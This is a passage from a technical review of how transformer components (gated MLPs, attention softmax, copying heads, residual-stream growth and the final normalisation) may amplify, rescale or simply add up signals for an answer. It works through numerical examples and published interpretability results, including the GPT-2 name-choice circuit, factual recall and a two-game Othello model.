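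This evidence comes almost entirely from weights, so it doesn't show how often the gates open, and Gerstner and Schütze leave ablation experiments to future work. The cosines were rarely close to 1, so the neurons add something related to what they read rather than an exact copy. For example, a neuron might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin". The pattern may not extend to older models, since earlier research on GPT-2, which has no gates, found the neurons that shrink their own input mostly in its early layers.

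*Chaos in reason (2026)* measures how gated MLPs respond to very small changes in their input. For a gated neuron, the slope in the first formula becomes the sum of two parts, one for the change in the linear reading and one for the change in the gate. At every layer of the network studied, the MLP could enlarge some small changes by a factor above 1. The average factor over all directions was above 1 in all but the first few layers. These figures include enlargement in directions that favour no particular answer.

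The clearest case of squaring comes from values that carry no answer at all. In many models, a few entries of the stream at a few tokens are several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these spikes to one or two early blocks, chiefly MLPs. In Llama 2 7B, the gates of the responsible MLP barely altered their readings on the affected tokens, and the gate and linear weights of the key neurons pointed along nearly the same line. Each affected entry $k$ of the output was then approximately

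$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s_\star \cdot \tilde{z})^2$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is the normalised stream, $s_\star$ is a direction shared by all the affected entries, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. Because normalisation fixes the length of $\tilde{z}$, only its angle to $s_\star$ matters. If the cosine between them rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the output grows 81 times. After that it can grow by at most another 23%, since a cosine cannot exceed 1.

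The spikes stay in the residual stream through the middle layers, until late blocks nearly cancel them by writing almost the same values with the opposite sign. They hardly vary with the prompt, so they don't favour one answer over another. Sun and colleagues could suppress them without harming the model's predictions. A gated MLP can produce an enormous squared response, but this case gives no reason to think that models use such a response to strengthen an answer.

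### Attention scores and the softmax

An attention head scores each available position and passes the scores through a softmax to get weights that sum to 1. It then outputs the weighted average of the vectors it computes from those positions.

Suppose a head has two positions to choose from. From one it would write +3 logits for the right answer, and from the other −3. If the first position's score is higher by $\Delta$, its weight is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, and the head writes

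$$3p - 3(1 - p) = 3\tanh(\Delta/2)$$

| Score gap | Attention to the helpful position | Head's output (logits) | Extra output per unit of gap, for a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.0 | 0.01 |

Suppose component A, which has a direct effect of 0.2 logits, also widens the score gap by 2. If the gap was 0 before, the head's output rises by 2.3 logits and A's total effect is about 2.5, so its gain is about 12. If other components had already made the gap 4, the head's output would rise by only 0.09 logits and A's gain would be about 1.5, even though A's output is the same. The head's response saturates because the softmax already puts nearly all its weight on one position, and the head can write at most 3 logits from there.

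Competition from other positions also weakens the response. With 100 positions at equal scores, raising one score by 2 lifts its attention weight from 1% to only 7%, and reaching 50% would take a rise of 4.6. The same write can therefore have a much smaller effect in a long prompt than in a short one.

### How a write reaches one particular head

Every later head reads the same stream, so a component's output must match the weights of a particular head to influence where it looks. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work this out by splitting a head's scoring matrix into pairs of directions. One direction in each pair applies to the position that attends and the other to the position that receives attention. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is a sum over the pairs:

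$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_k (z_i \cdot q_k)\; c_k\; (b_k \cdot z_j)$$

$q_k$ and $b_k$ are the paired directions, and $c_k$ is the fixed strength of that pair in the head's weights. Since $z_i$ is a sum of component outputs, the score is exactly the sum of one term for each component and pair.

Suppose a component writes 0.5 along $q_k$, the strength $c_k$ is 4, and the reading along $b_k$ is 1 at the helpful position and 0 at the other. The score gap grows by 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 2, which raises attention to the helpful position from 50% to 88% in the table. If the reading along $b_k$ were 1 at both positions, both scores would rise by 2 and the attention would not change. A component whose output is perpendicular to every $q_k$ has no effect on the head's attention through the query, however large that output is.

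Franco and colleagues identified the contributions that matter by removing them one at a time, strongest first, until the head's attention to the chosen position fell below a threshold. They applied the method to three tasks in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Most of the signals they found ran along a single direction of the head's matrix. Removing sets of these signals often had a measurable effect on a task of choosing between two names, even though the stream vector's length hardly changed and its cosine with the original stayed close to 0.99.

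This result is consistent with a sensitive reader, but it doesn't measure gain, because it compares the length of a vector with performance on a task. The signals that a head received also differed with the format of the prompt, so a gain measured on one format may not hold for another.

### An attention route in GPT-2 small

The task of choosing between two names comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a classic study of how a language model does something simple. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads:

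- **Heads that detect the repeated name.** At the second "John", several heads look back to the first "John" or to the token after it, and write information about its position.
- **S-Inhibition heads.** At the last token, four heads in layers 7 and 8 collect this information from the second "John".
- **Name Mover heads.** Three heads in layers 9 and 10 look back at the names and copy whichever one they attend to. On average they give 59% of their attention to "Mary".

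The S-Inhibition heads act on the Name Movers' queries, the part of a head's calculation that determines which tokens it attends to. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced only the S-Inhibition heads' contribution to those queries, using values from prompts with three unrelated names. The Name Movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the logit difference fell.

The S-Inhibition heads send two kinds of information, the repeated name itself and the position where it first appeared. Together these account for all of the Name Movers' average preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John", and position matters more. Position information doesn't favour "Mary" as the next word, so the softmax route can turn a signal with no preference for the right answer into several logits in its favour. The 2022 study doesn't report a direct effect for the S-Inhibition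 heads. If they have none, this is pure mediation and their gain is undefined.

*Talking Heads (2024)* shows that this message can be narrow. Scaling a single one-dimensional part of an inhibition head's output was enough to switch the Name Mover's attention to the other name. Scaling parts of random heads did not have this effect.

Multiplying existing activations can also reverse the final answer. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, trained multipliers that could rescale activations in GPT-2 models but not add new directions. On the task with two names and on questions about capitals, the multipliers reversed the model's preference about as well as added vectors did. In GPT-2 XL they needed 912 numbers, while added vectors would have needed about 1.46 million. But the training procedure chose these multipliers, and some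 can be negative, which reverses an activation. The experiment shows that later layers respond to the size of existing activations, but not that the model enlarges them by itself.

Competition for attention can also weaken the original circuit's preference for the correct name. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases. Adding a third "John" instead did not have this effect. The S-Inhibition heads also attended to the repeated "Mary", although the researchers say they do not fully understand what happens on these prompts.

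The study doesn't settle what role the MLPs play. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little damage, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues also counted effects that passed through later MLPs as part of a head's "direct" effect, so if an MLP enlarged a Name Mover's output, they would have attributed the increase to the head. Removing the Name Movers doesn't isolate their contribution either. When the researchers removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying.

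### Heads that copy a signal

Once a head attends to a position, it can enlarge a signal there by copying it. Suppose a head gives the source position an attention weight of $p$ and writes $c$ units along $s$ for each unit it reads along $s$. A signal of size $x$ at the source then adds $p\,c\,x$ at the destination, the position where the head writes. If three heads each have $c = 0.5$ and $p = 1$, a signal of 1 at the source adds 1.5 at the destination.

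This route is linear while the attention weights stay fixed. It saturates when $p$ reaches 1. Spreading the signal over more positions doesn't raise that limit, because a head averages over its sources. If five positions each carry a signal of 1 and the head splits its attention equally among them, it adds $c$, not $5c$.

Copying and redirection can also work together. Suppose a signal doubles, and the increase also moves the head's attention to it from 50% to 88%. If $c$ is the head's output at full attention to the original signal, the output grows from $0.5c$ to $1.76c$, about 3.5 times. The output grows roughly with the square of the signal until the attention weight approaches 1.

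The Name Movers are strong candidates for heads that copy. Wang and colleagues passed each name through a head's weights as if the head attended to nothing else. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the Name Movers, against less than 20% for an average head. This score measures what the heads copy but not how strongly, so it doesn't give a value for $c$. Two other heads in the same circuit do nearly the opposite. They write the negative of whichever name they attend to, so copying can shrink a signal as well as enlarge it.

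### Translation into a visible direction

Translation gives an effect on the logits to a signal $w$ that has no direct effect along the answer direction $u$. A neuron that reads $w$ along $r$ and writes along $o$ adds

$$\frac{\phi'\,(w \cdot r)\,(o \cdot u)}{\sigma(z^L)}$$

to the logit difference. With a slope of 1, a reading $w \cdot r$ of 3, an output alignment $o \cdot u$ of 0.5 and a divisor of 1, the signal's effect goes from 0 to 1.5 logits. An attention head can do the same with the matrix that maps what it reads to what it writes.

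The component that translates a signal limits how much the signal can grow. A neuron doesn't respond to input below its threshold, and an attention head's output is limited by what the positions it attends to provide. Even when a neuron or head is fully active, it doesn't enlarge the part of a signal that lies outside the direction it reads.

### The MLP route in factual recall

Factual recall in GPT-2 small may illustrate several ways of enlarging a signal at once. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, used 15 prompt templates and 15 countries, with prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 had the largest positive effect on the answer. Both attend mainly to the country and bring it to the last token. The layer 9 head also does some of the conversion from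 country to capital, since its weights turn a country's token alone into a list of candidates that includes some capitals.

Lv and colleagues then examined how the layer 9 MLP affects what the heads have written. They approximated its output $m^9$ as a weighted sum of the outputs of the 12 heads in that layer, the incoming stream and a constant vector:

$$m^9 \approx b + \sum_h w_h\,a^{9,h} + w_r\,z$$

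If a head's weight is positive, the MLP writes more of what the head wrote, and if it is negative, the MLP erases some of it. Head 8 received a weight of +0.08. The only other positive weights were +0.04 for another head and +0.05 for the incoming stream. The rest ranged from −0.01 to −0.64.

The paper concludes that the MLP makes head 8's output stand out. The numbers support this, but mostly because the MLP shrinks another head's output. Head 8's output grows to 1.08 times its size, while the output of the head with a weight of −0.64 shrinks to 0.36 times its size. If the two outputs had started out equal, head 8's would end up three times as large, with little of the difference due to its growth. The 8% figure in the compounding example matches head 8's growth, but no evidence here suggests that 20 layers would repeat it.

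The weights also come from a fit rather than an intervention. To check the fit, Lv and colleagues replaced the real MLP outputs with the approximations. The average logit of the right capital hardly changed (13.08 against 13.15), but this is a weak test of the individual weights. All the prompts contain the same kind of question, so the constant vector can absorb much of what the MLP does. A stronger test would double head 8's output and measure whether the MLP's output in that direction increases.

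The same paper describes the head in layer 10 as an "amplifier" for the layer 9 head. The layer 10 head is active across many tasks, and it copies the country directly from the country token's position. If its attention stayed the same without the layer 9 head, it would write the same thing, and the effect would be accumulation rather than amplification. The researchers measured each head's effect on the output, which does not show whether one head depends on the other.

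The layer 10 MLP is the paper's main example of translation. The logit lens favours the country before this MLP and the capital after it. Yet the MLP's output has a cosine of only 0.048 with the country's column of the unembedding and 0.034 with the capital's. Lv and colleagues suggest that the small part of the output that lies in the plane of these two columns turns the residual stream from the country towards the capital. The in-plane part of the full output had a cosine of 0.361 with the direction "capital minus country", while the in-plane part of $b$, the constant vector in their approximation, had a cosine of 0.946.

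The second figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the plane has only two dimensions and about one random direction in ten would match equally well. A constant vector can favour capitals over countries in general, which would explain the switch from a country to a capital. But it is the same for every country, so it can't select Paris for France. The information about which capital to choose must come from elsewhere, for example from the layer 9 head.

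Support for an answer can peak before the end of the network. In GPT-2 small, the probability of the right capital fell sharply in the last two layers. Lv and colleagues traced much of this drop to last-layer heads that add common words and to an MLP that pushes the residual stream towards an average token. Suppressing both effects raised the right capital's probability from 5.5% to 25.9%.

### How much does an MLP help the correct token?

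On ordinary text, the last MLP of GPT-2 small has a much smaller effect than the word "amplifier" suggests. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) compared the model's predictions with and without this MLP on about 500,000 tokens from Wikipedia, grouped by the state of seven neurons that are normally active. The MLP multiplied the probability of the correct next token by 1.15 on average when all seven were silent, and by 0.85 when all seven were active. Only 15% of the tokens were in groups with a factor above 1.

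The MLP was still useful, since removing it raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, by 10% to 43% depending on the group. Balogh attributes the contrast to the MLP redistributing probability across many tokens rather than concentrating it on the correct one. Perplexity also heavily penalises very low probabilities for the correct token, so an MLP can improve it by preventing a few of these, even if it lowers that token's average probability.

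The grouping resembles a switch, because one neuron was active mainly when the other seven were inactive. But removing that neuron changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so the neuron indicates the MLP's state without controlling it. The pattern did not appear as cleanly in GPT-2 medium or large.

These factors describe one MLP in the last layer, where Lv and colleagues also found that the model reduces its support for the right answer. No later component can respond to that MLP, so the experiment measures only the MLP's own contribution to the output. The experiment also does not vary an earlier signal and measure the MLP's response. An MLP in the middle of the network could have a larger gain for a particular signal, but Balogh's average shows that an MLP can be important to the model without boosting the correct token much.

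## How much of the growth is rescaling or plain addition?

Rescaling can explain why a model becomes more or less confident, but not why one answer overtakes another. Addition explains more, because late layers contribute heavily to the final prediction and seem to depend little on one another. Neither explains cases in which a later component changes its output because of an earlier signal.

### The stream gets longer with depth

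In a pre-norm transformer, such as the Llama and Qwen models, normalisation acts on what each component reads and leaves the stream itself alone. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) sets out the steps of one layer for the Qwen-2.5 family. With the normalisation written in full, they are

$$\hat z = z + \text{Attn}\left(\gamma_a \odot \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\right), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \hat z + \text{MLP}\left(\gamma_m \odot \frac{\hat z}{\sigma(\hat z)}\right)$$

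Here $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_m$ are learned weights, one for each entry of the stream, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Doubling $z$ also doubles $\sigma(z)$, so the component receives the same input and writes the same output. Increasing the stream's norm alone therefore does not make later components write larger outputs.

The stream nevertheless grows. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. The stream's length increased by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, making it 4.9 times as long overall.

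Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations for the growth. Later components might have larger weights and so write longer vectors to the residual stream, whatever they read from it. Or the stream might contain more features at greater depth, and components might write more when they read more features. Two tests favoured larger weights. The matrices that determine what attention heads write grew at about the same rate as the heads' actual output. And when the researchers fed the MLPs random vectors of a fixed size, the outputs in layers 30 to 43 grew at the same rate as in normal use. But the random vectors activated four times as many neurons as real inputs do, and no single set of MLP weights grew at the expected rate.

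How much a write lengthens the stream also depends on its direction. To lengthen a stream of 100 units by 4.5%, a write at a right angle to it must be about 30 units long, while a write in the same direction needs only 4.5. Heimersheim and Turner found that writes of the observed sizes would produce far less growth than observed if they were all at right angles to the stream, so layers must write partly along its existing direction. This need not strengthen any particular signal, since much of that direction may be the same for every prompt.

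The stream also grows in newer models, at different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the layers it analysed, the stream became 4.4 times as long in Qwen3-8B-Base but only 1.5 times as long in Gemma-2-2B. Csordás and colleagues observed rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. However, Heimersheim and Turner found that the stream shrinks in some models from EleutherAI, a research group.

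The first token can also inflate the average vector length. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the length of the first token's stream vector spikes by a factor of 310 at layer 2. If one vector in a 100-token prompt is 310 times as long as each of the others, the average length is about four times the typical one. Heimersheim and Turner left the first token out of their averages.

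### A signal that nothing renews loses its share

If a component writes a vector of length 2 when the stream has a length of 20, the vector's length is 10% of the stream's. Once the stream has grown to 200, that share falls to 1%, and later components receive the vector after normalisation at a tenth of its former strength. At 4.5% growth per layer, a signal's share halves about every 16 layers unless some component renews it.

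A signal can therefore get longer and still lose influence. Over 20 layers at this rate, the stream becomes 2.4 times as long. The signal in the earlier compounding example, which grows by 8% per layer to 4.7 times its length, nearly doubles its share of the stream's length. If a signal grows by only 4% per layer, its share falls by 9%. A fivefold rise in a signal's length between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL would barely increase its share.

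Stream growth also changes the formula for neurons that write back what they read. Let $\sigma_l$ be the divisor at layer $l$. For a signal too small to affect that divisor, the growth per layer is

$$g_l = 1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_l}\sum_i \phi'_i\,(r_i \cdot s)\,(o_i \cdot s)$$

If every layer had the same weights, the second term would shrink as the stream grew, and the compounding would fade. In GPT2-XL, the MLPs' output grows at about the same rate as the stream, which can offset the larger divisor. Larger outputs in late layers can therefore let a signal keep compounding, but they also enlarge everything else the layer writes.

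Transformer designers disagree about whether stream growth is a fault. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes it as dilution, because deeper layers must learn ever larger outputs to keep a meaningful share of the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the same write can turn a short stream considerably but barely affects a long one. For example, a write of length 2 at a right angle to the stream turns a stream of length 20 by almost 6 degrees, but a stream of length 200 by only 0.6 degrees.

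*LayerRoPE* (2026) takes the opposite view. It found that the learned normalisation weights grow with depth in 16 pretrained models, and interprets this as a code for each layer's position. Its design makes the stream's variance 4 to 100 times larger than in the models it modifies, yet reaches the lowest loss at every scale tested. Large streams may therefore be harmless if each layer can adjust how strongly it reads and writes. A larger normalisation weight makes a component read a faded signal more strongly, but it also enlarges everything else in the same entry of the stream by the same factor.

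### The last normalisation rescales every logit difference

Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by its size once more. If the whole stream shrank by 20%, the logits would stay the same, because the divisor would shrink by 20% too. The logits would change if the stream shrank only in directions that the unembedding barely reads.

For example, suppose the stream has a part of length 3 along the answer direction and a perpendicular part of length 4 that affects no logit. The total length is 5. If the perpendicular part shrinks to 2.65, the total length falls by 20%, to 4. The answer part's share of the length rises from 3/5 to 3/4, so the logit difference becomes 1.25 times as large. Every other logit difference grows by the same factor.

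A logit difference of 4 would then become 5, which raises the odds of "Rome" over "Paris" from 55:1 to 148:1. Rescaling cannot change which of the two ranks higher.

Rescaling usually works against growth across layers, because the logit lens divides by the residual stream's current size, which in most of the models measured is larger near the end of the network than in the middle. In GPT2-XL, a vector written at layer 5 and not reinforced by later layers would count about a fifth as much in the lens after layer 41. If the lens still shows the right answer's lead growing, later layers must have added to that lead faster than the stream grew, or turned an existing signal towards the answer direction.

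### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

The confidence-regulating neurons described earlier, which Stolfo and colleagues call entropy neurons, act mainly through this last division. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding makes almost no use of about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the entropy neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into those dimensions.

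For six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect of ablation on the model's loss. It made no significant difference for a comparison group of 100 randomly chosen neurons.

If freezing the divisor removes four fifths of a neuron's effect, the narrower definition of direct effect gives the neuron a gain of 5. The wider definition gives any last-layer neuron a gain of 1, because no later component can respond to it.

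An earlier signal can control this kind of rescaling. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row. During the repetition, the model became much more confident and one entropy neuron became more active. When the researchers capped that neuron at its average from the first copy, entropy during the repetition fell by up to 70%. When they disabled three attention heads that detect repeated text, by making them attend only to the first token, the neuron's activity fell almost to its level from the first copy.

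In this case, the signal makes the model less confident. Stolfo and colleagues describe the neuron as a hedge that slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. The 70% figure may also make the change in the logits seem larger than it was. With only two possible answers, increasing the logit difference by a factor of about 1.4, from 4 to 5.5, lowers the entropy by 71%.

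A neuron has to add a very large vector to the residual stream to rescale the logits substantially. If it adds a vector half as long as the stream, at a right angle to it and in directions that the unembedding ignores, every logit difference shrinks by only 11%. Halving the differences would require a vector 1.7 times as long as the stream.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters from several families, including Pythia, Gemma and Llama 2. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* describes an architecture with a similar separation, in which one stream holds the direction and another holds the length. The length controls the temperature, a number that scales all the logits. This design shows that length can set confidence independently of direction, but it is not evidence that larger standard models have entropy neurons.

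The same study by Stolfo and colleagues describes neurons that shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If the right answer is four times as common as the wrong one, and these neurons add 0.5 logits per unit of log frequency, the right answer's lead grows by 0.7 logits. This is addition because the increase is the same whether or not earlier layers have identified the landmark in the prompt.

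### Late layers seem to work largely independently

Csordás and colleagues measured the length of the vector each layer adds to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, relative to the length of the stream itself. This ratio was steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the added vectors also changed near the middle, from partly against the stream's existing direction in many first-half layers to partly along it in the second half.

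As mentioned earlier, they also found that late layers matter for the prediction but have little influence on one another. Their measure was the change in a later layer's write, relative to its normal size, after they skipped an earlier layer. If $c_k$ is the normal write of layer $k$ and $\bar c_k$ is its write after the skip, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert c_k - \bar c_k \rVert}{\lVert c_k \rVert}$$

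They used ten maths problems and took the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so that even a rare dependence would count. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model still had much less influence on later layers than skipping one in the first half.

Accumulation would produce this pattern. If 40 late layers each independently add 0.1 to the logit difference, together they add 4.0, and skipping one removes only 2.5% of that total.

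But a small relative change in what a layer writes can include a large change in its support for the answer. Suppose a late layer writes a vector of length 10, of which only 0.5 lies along the answer direction, and that 0.5 appears only because of an early component. Removing the early component would eliminate the layer's support for the answer but change the vector it writes by only 5%. Csordás and colleagues measured whole vectors, so their result is strong evidence about most of what late layers write, but weaker evidence about any particular signal.

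The directions Csordás and colleagues found also seem to conflict with Gerstner and Schütze's weight comparison, in which neurons tended to strengthen what they read in the early-middle layers and weaken it in the last ones. But Csordás and colleagues compared everything a layer adds to the stream with the stream as a whole, not the weights of single neurons, and a direction shared by every prompt could dominate that comparison. Neither method isolates a signal for one answer.

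*DepthBench* (2026) compares a 32-layer pre-norm model with two designs that replace the plain residual sum, called Full AttnRes and HC. In the pre-norm model, only about 1% of the scores for one late layer's influence on another exceeded 0.45, compared with roughly 16% in Full AttnRes and 7% in HC. The order of the layers also mattered less in the pre-norm model. About 8% of its scores for changing the order of a pair of layers exceeded 0.15, compared with 46% in Full AttnRes and 35% in HC. Weak dependence between late layers therefore seems to come partly from the plain residual sum, not from language modelling alone.

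### Prediction neurons and suppression neurons

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. The models were robust to both changes in the middle layers, where swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. Overall, the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy.

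If a layer depended heavily on the one just before it, swapping the two should do serious harm. But this test might not detect dependence over longer distances. If layer 25 responds to a signal from layer 5, it still receives that signal when layers 24 and 25 are swapped.

Lad and colleagues hypothesize that models process text in four overlapping stages. In their account, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next layers build features of the text. From about the middle, the model turns those features into predictions, and the last layers sharpen the result.

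The third stage is a plausible source of addition. Across 11 models, neurons that promote particular tokens appeared around the middle of the network and were most common about 85% of the way through. To test whether such neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next word would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons were more accurate than any single-neuron probe. This fits the idea that many small contributions add up, but it doesn't show that the neurons act independently, because they may all respond to the same earlier signal.

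In the last layers, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumbered those that promote them. By suppressing a wrong answer, a model can favor the right answer more strongly without raising the right answer's logit. If the right answer has a logit of 5 and the wrong one a logit of 4, lowering the wrong one to 2 increases the logit difference from 1 to 3. MLP outputs had the largest norms near the end of the network, so a suppression neuron there can have a large direct effect without responding to a weak signal for the right answer. In some Pythia models, entropy rose in the final layers, so late layers do not always make predictions more confident.

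An answer can also rise in the logit lens because an older token fades. Many smaller models use the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the output, so the residual stream at each position starts out close to the current token's vector. Lys, Gripon and colleagues followed 1,000 text sequences through Gemma-2-2B in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) and found that the stream shifted from the current token towards the next one around layer 17 of 26. After "The Colosseum is in", an early lens reading might favour "in". As "in" fades, "Rome" can climb the ranking even if its lead over "Paris" stays the same.

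Lys and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models that could shrink the existing stream before adding a layer's output. When the models learned where to do this, their benchmark scores rose by about 0.3 to 0.8 points. Reducing old content can slightly improve predictions without enlarging the new content.

### A sum can select an answer that none of its parts selects

Addition can look like multiplication when several components raise the logits of overlapping sets of words. Suppose one component adds 2 to the logit of every capital city, and another adds 2 to the logit of every word connected with France. "Paris" gains 4, while "Rome" and "Lyon" gain 2 each. Together the components raise "Paris" more than any other candidate, although neither does so alone.

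The effect looks stronger still in odds, since each addition of 2 logits multiplies the odds of "Paris" over an unrelated word by about 7.4. But the components have not influenced each other. Removing the one that favours capitals reduces the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon" by exactly 2 logits, which is that component's direct effect, so its gain is 1.

This gives another possible reading of the earlier factual recall study in GPT-2 small. If the MLP adds a constant push towards capitals and the attention heads add information about the country, the sum alone could single out the right capital.

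### Late contributions when a model must avoid a word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* measures how much late layers contribute when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct must answer a question without using a forbidden word. The study separates successes, where the model's most likely answer avoids the word, from failures, where that answer contains the word. The figures below are for prompts where the model gives the forbidden word at least 80% probability when not instructed to avoid it.

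| Contribution to the forbidden word's logit in the last layer | Successes | Failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | +9.7 | +12.4 | 2.8 |
| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sum | +8.5 | +11.7 | 3.2 |

The MLP accounts for about 87% of the difference in the last layer. In the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability is near zero until layer 21 and rises only in the last six layers, ending at 0.22 in successes and 0.86 in failures. The MLP's share is measured on a single logit, so it does not show how much the MLP also raised competing words.

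The comparison between prompts suggests that the large late contributions are more than plain accumulation. Without the instruction, the last layer contributed almost the same amount in both groups. The difference appears only with the instruction, so the MLP must respond to something that the instruction changes. The study doesn't measure how large that change was when it reached the MLP, so the MLP's gain is unknown.

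Activation patching gives some idea of where the effect comes from. On 250 prompts covering all levels of baseline probability, the study replaced the stream at the answer position with its value from a run without the instruction. In successes, replacing it after the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, the instruction's full effect at that position. Replacing it one layer earlier raised the probability by 0.24, but replacing it after layer 24 or 25 raised it by only 0.02 to 0.07.

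The last two layers could therefore restore most of the suppression after the experimenter had removed the instruction's earlier effects from the answer position, possibly by using information about the instruction from other positions. Most of the suppression probably did not come from a weak signal that grew steadily at the answer position. When suppression failed, the instruction made the word more likely on average, and the patch had its largest effect as early as layer 24, so an earlier signal could have contributed more in those cases.

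### Observations that neither process can explain

The table compares rescaling and independent addition as explanations for observations that researchers might otherwise attribute to amplification. Direct effects here include the final divisor's response.

| Observation | Rescaling alone | Independent addition alone |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer's lead in the logit lens rises through the layers | Only if the divisor shrinks | Yes |
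| The right answer overtakes a wrong one | No | Yes |
| Removing a component changes all logit differences by the same percentage | Yes | Only by coincidence |
| Removing a component lowers the logit difference by several times its direct effect | No | No |
| A later component writes more for the right answer when an earlier signal gets stronger | No | No |

The last two observations require a later component to respond to an earlier one. This happens in GPT-2 small's name-choice circuit, where earlier heads redirect the attention of later ones. The response could still come from multiplication, a threshold, or the softmax, which combines the two. Distinguishing these would require strengthening and weakening the signal and measuring how the response changes.

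## In which tasks has a growing signal been traced through the layers?

Researchers have traced a growing signal in a small model that must tell two board games apart and in larger models that compare two numbers. In both tasks, later components turn earlier information into a clearer signal for the answer. There is much less evidence that any of these components multiplies a weak signal that already favours the answer.

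### Two board games with conflicting rules

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. A move traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own, and all the trapped pieces change colour. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) alters one rule to make a second game, NoMidFlip, in which only the two pieces at the ends of the trapped line change colour and any between them stay as they are. Both games have the same starting position and the same rule for which moves are legal.

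An 8-layer transformer with 8 attention heads per layer was trained on 40 million lists of moves, half from each of two games. The model has to infer the game from the moves alone. When a list is legal in both games, as many are, the best prediction weights each game's legal moves by how probable that game is.

The evidence is often weak. Each training game picks its moves at random from the legal ones, so any particular move is more likely in the game that offers fewer choices. With both games equally common, the odds after $t$ moves that are legal in both are

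$$\frac{P(\text{Classic})}{P(\text{NoMidFlip})} = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{n_k^{\text{NoMidFlip}}}{n_k^{\text{Classic}}}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of legal moves at turn $k$. If the classic game offers 8 legal moves at some turn and NoMidFlip offers 10, that turn multiplies the odds of the classic game by 1.25. Five such turns bring them to about 3 to 1. A move that is legal in only one of the games settles the question.

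Chawla and colleagues tracked this evidence with probes that identify the game. They measured the probe's logit for the correct game minus its logit for the wrong one, before and after each attention layer and after each MLP. In layers 1 to 3, this margin was about 19% of its level after layer 4. The layer-4 MLP raised it roughly fivefold, and layer-5 attention then produced the largest single increase.

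To find the components responsible, the researchers set each component's output at the last move to zero and measured how much the margin in layer 5 fell.

| Component removed | Fall in the layer-5 margin |
|---|---|
| Layer-4 MLP | 3.97 |
| Layer-5 attention, all heads | 1.58 |
| Layer-5 attention, head 5 only | 1.77 |
| Layer-5 attention, next-strongest head only | 0.17 |
| Layer-5 MLP | 1.16 |

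Removing head 5 alone did more damage than removing all eight heads, so the others seem to slightly offset its effect. Zeroing the layer-4 MLP's output leaves head 5 with less to read, so the MLP's figure includes any loss that passes through layer 5. But the researchers zeroed that output only at the last move. Head 5 could still read it at earlier moves, so the test may miss part of the head's dependence on the MLP.

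### Does the layer-4 MLP amplify the early evidence?

Chawla and colleagues describe the layer-4 MLP as amplifying a faint early signal. But the fivefold figure is a ratio of probe margins, not of logit differences between moves. A probe's margin, like its accuracy, can rise without the signal growing. For bell-shaped distributions, a 55% smaller spread around each game's average would raise the margin fivefold.

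The MLP also appears to compute a rule-conflict feature from the model's representation of the board, which it could do even if the earlier layers held no estimate of which game was in progress. For each square, the researchers took the direction that separates its true state from the state it would have in the other game, and measured how much of the MLP's output lay along that direction. The average was 2.16 on squares where the two games disagreed and about zero elsewhere. Across squares, the size of this output had a correlation of 0.975 with how often the games disagree there.

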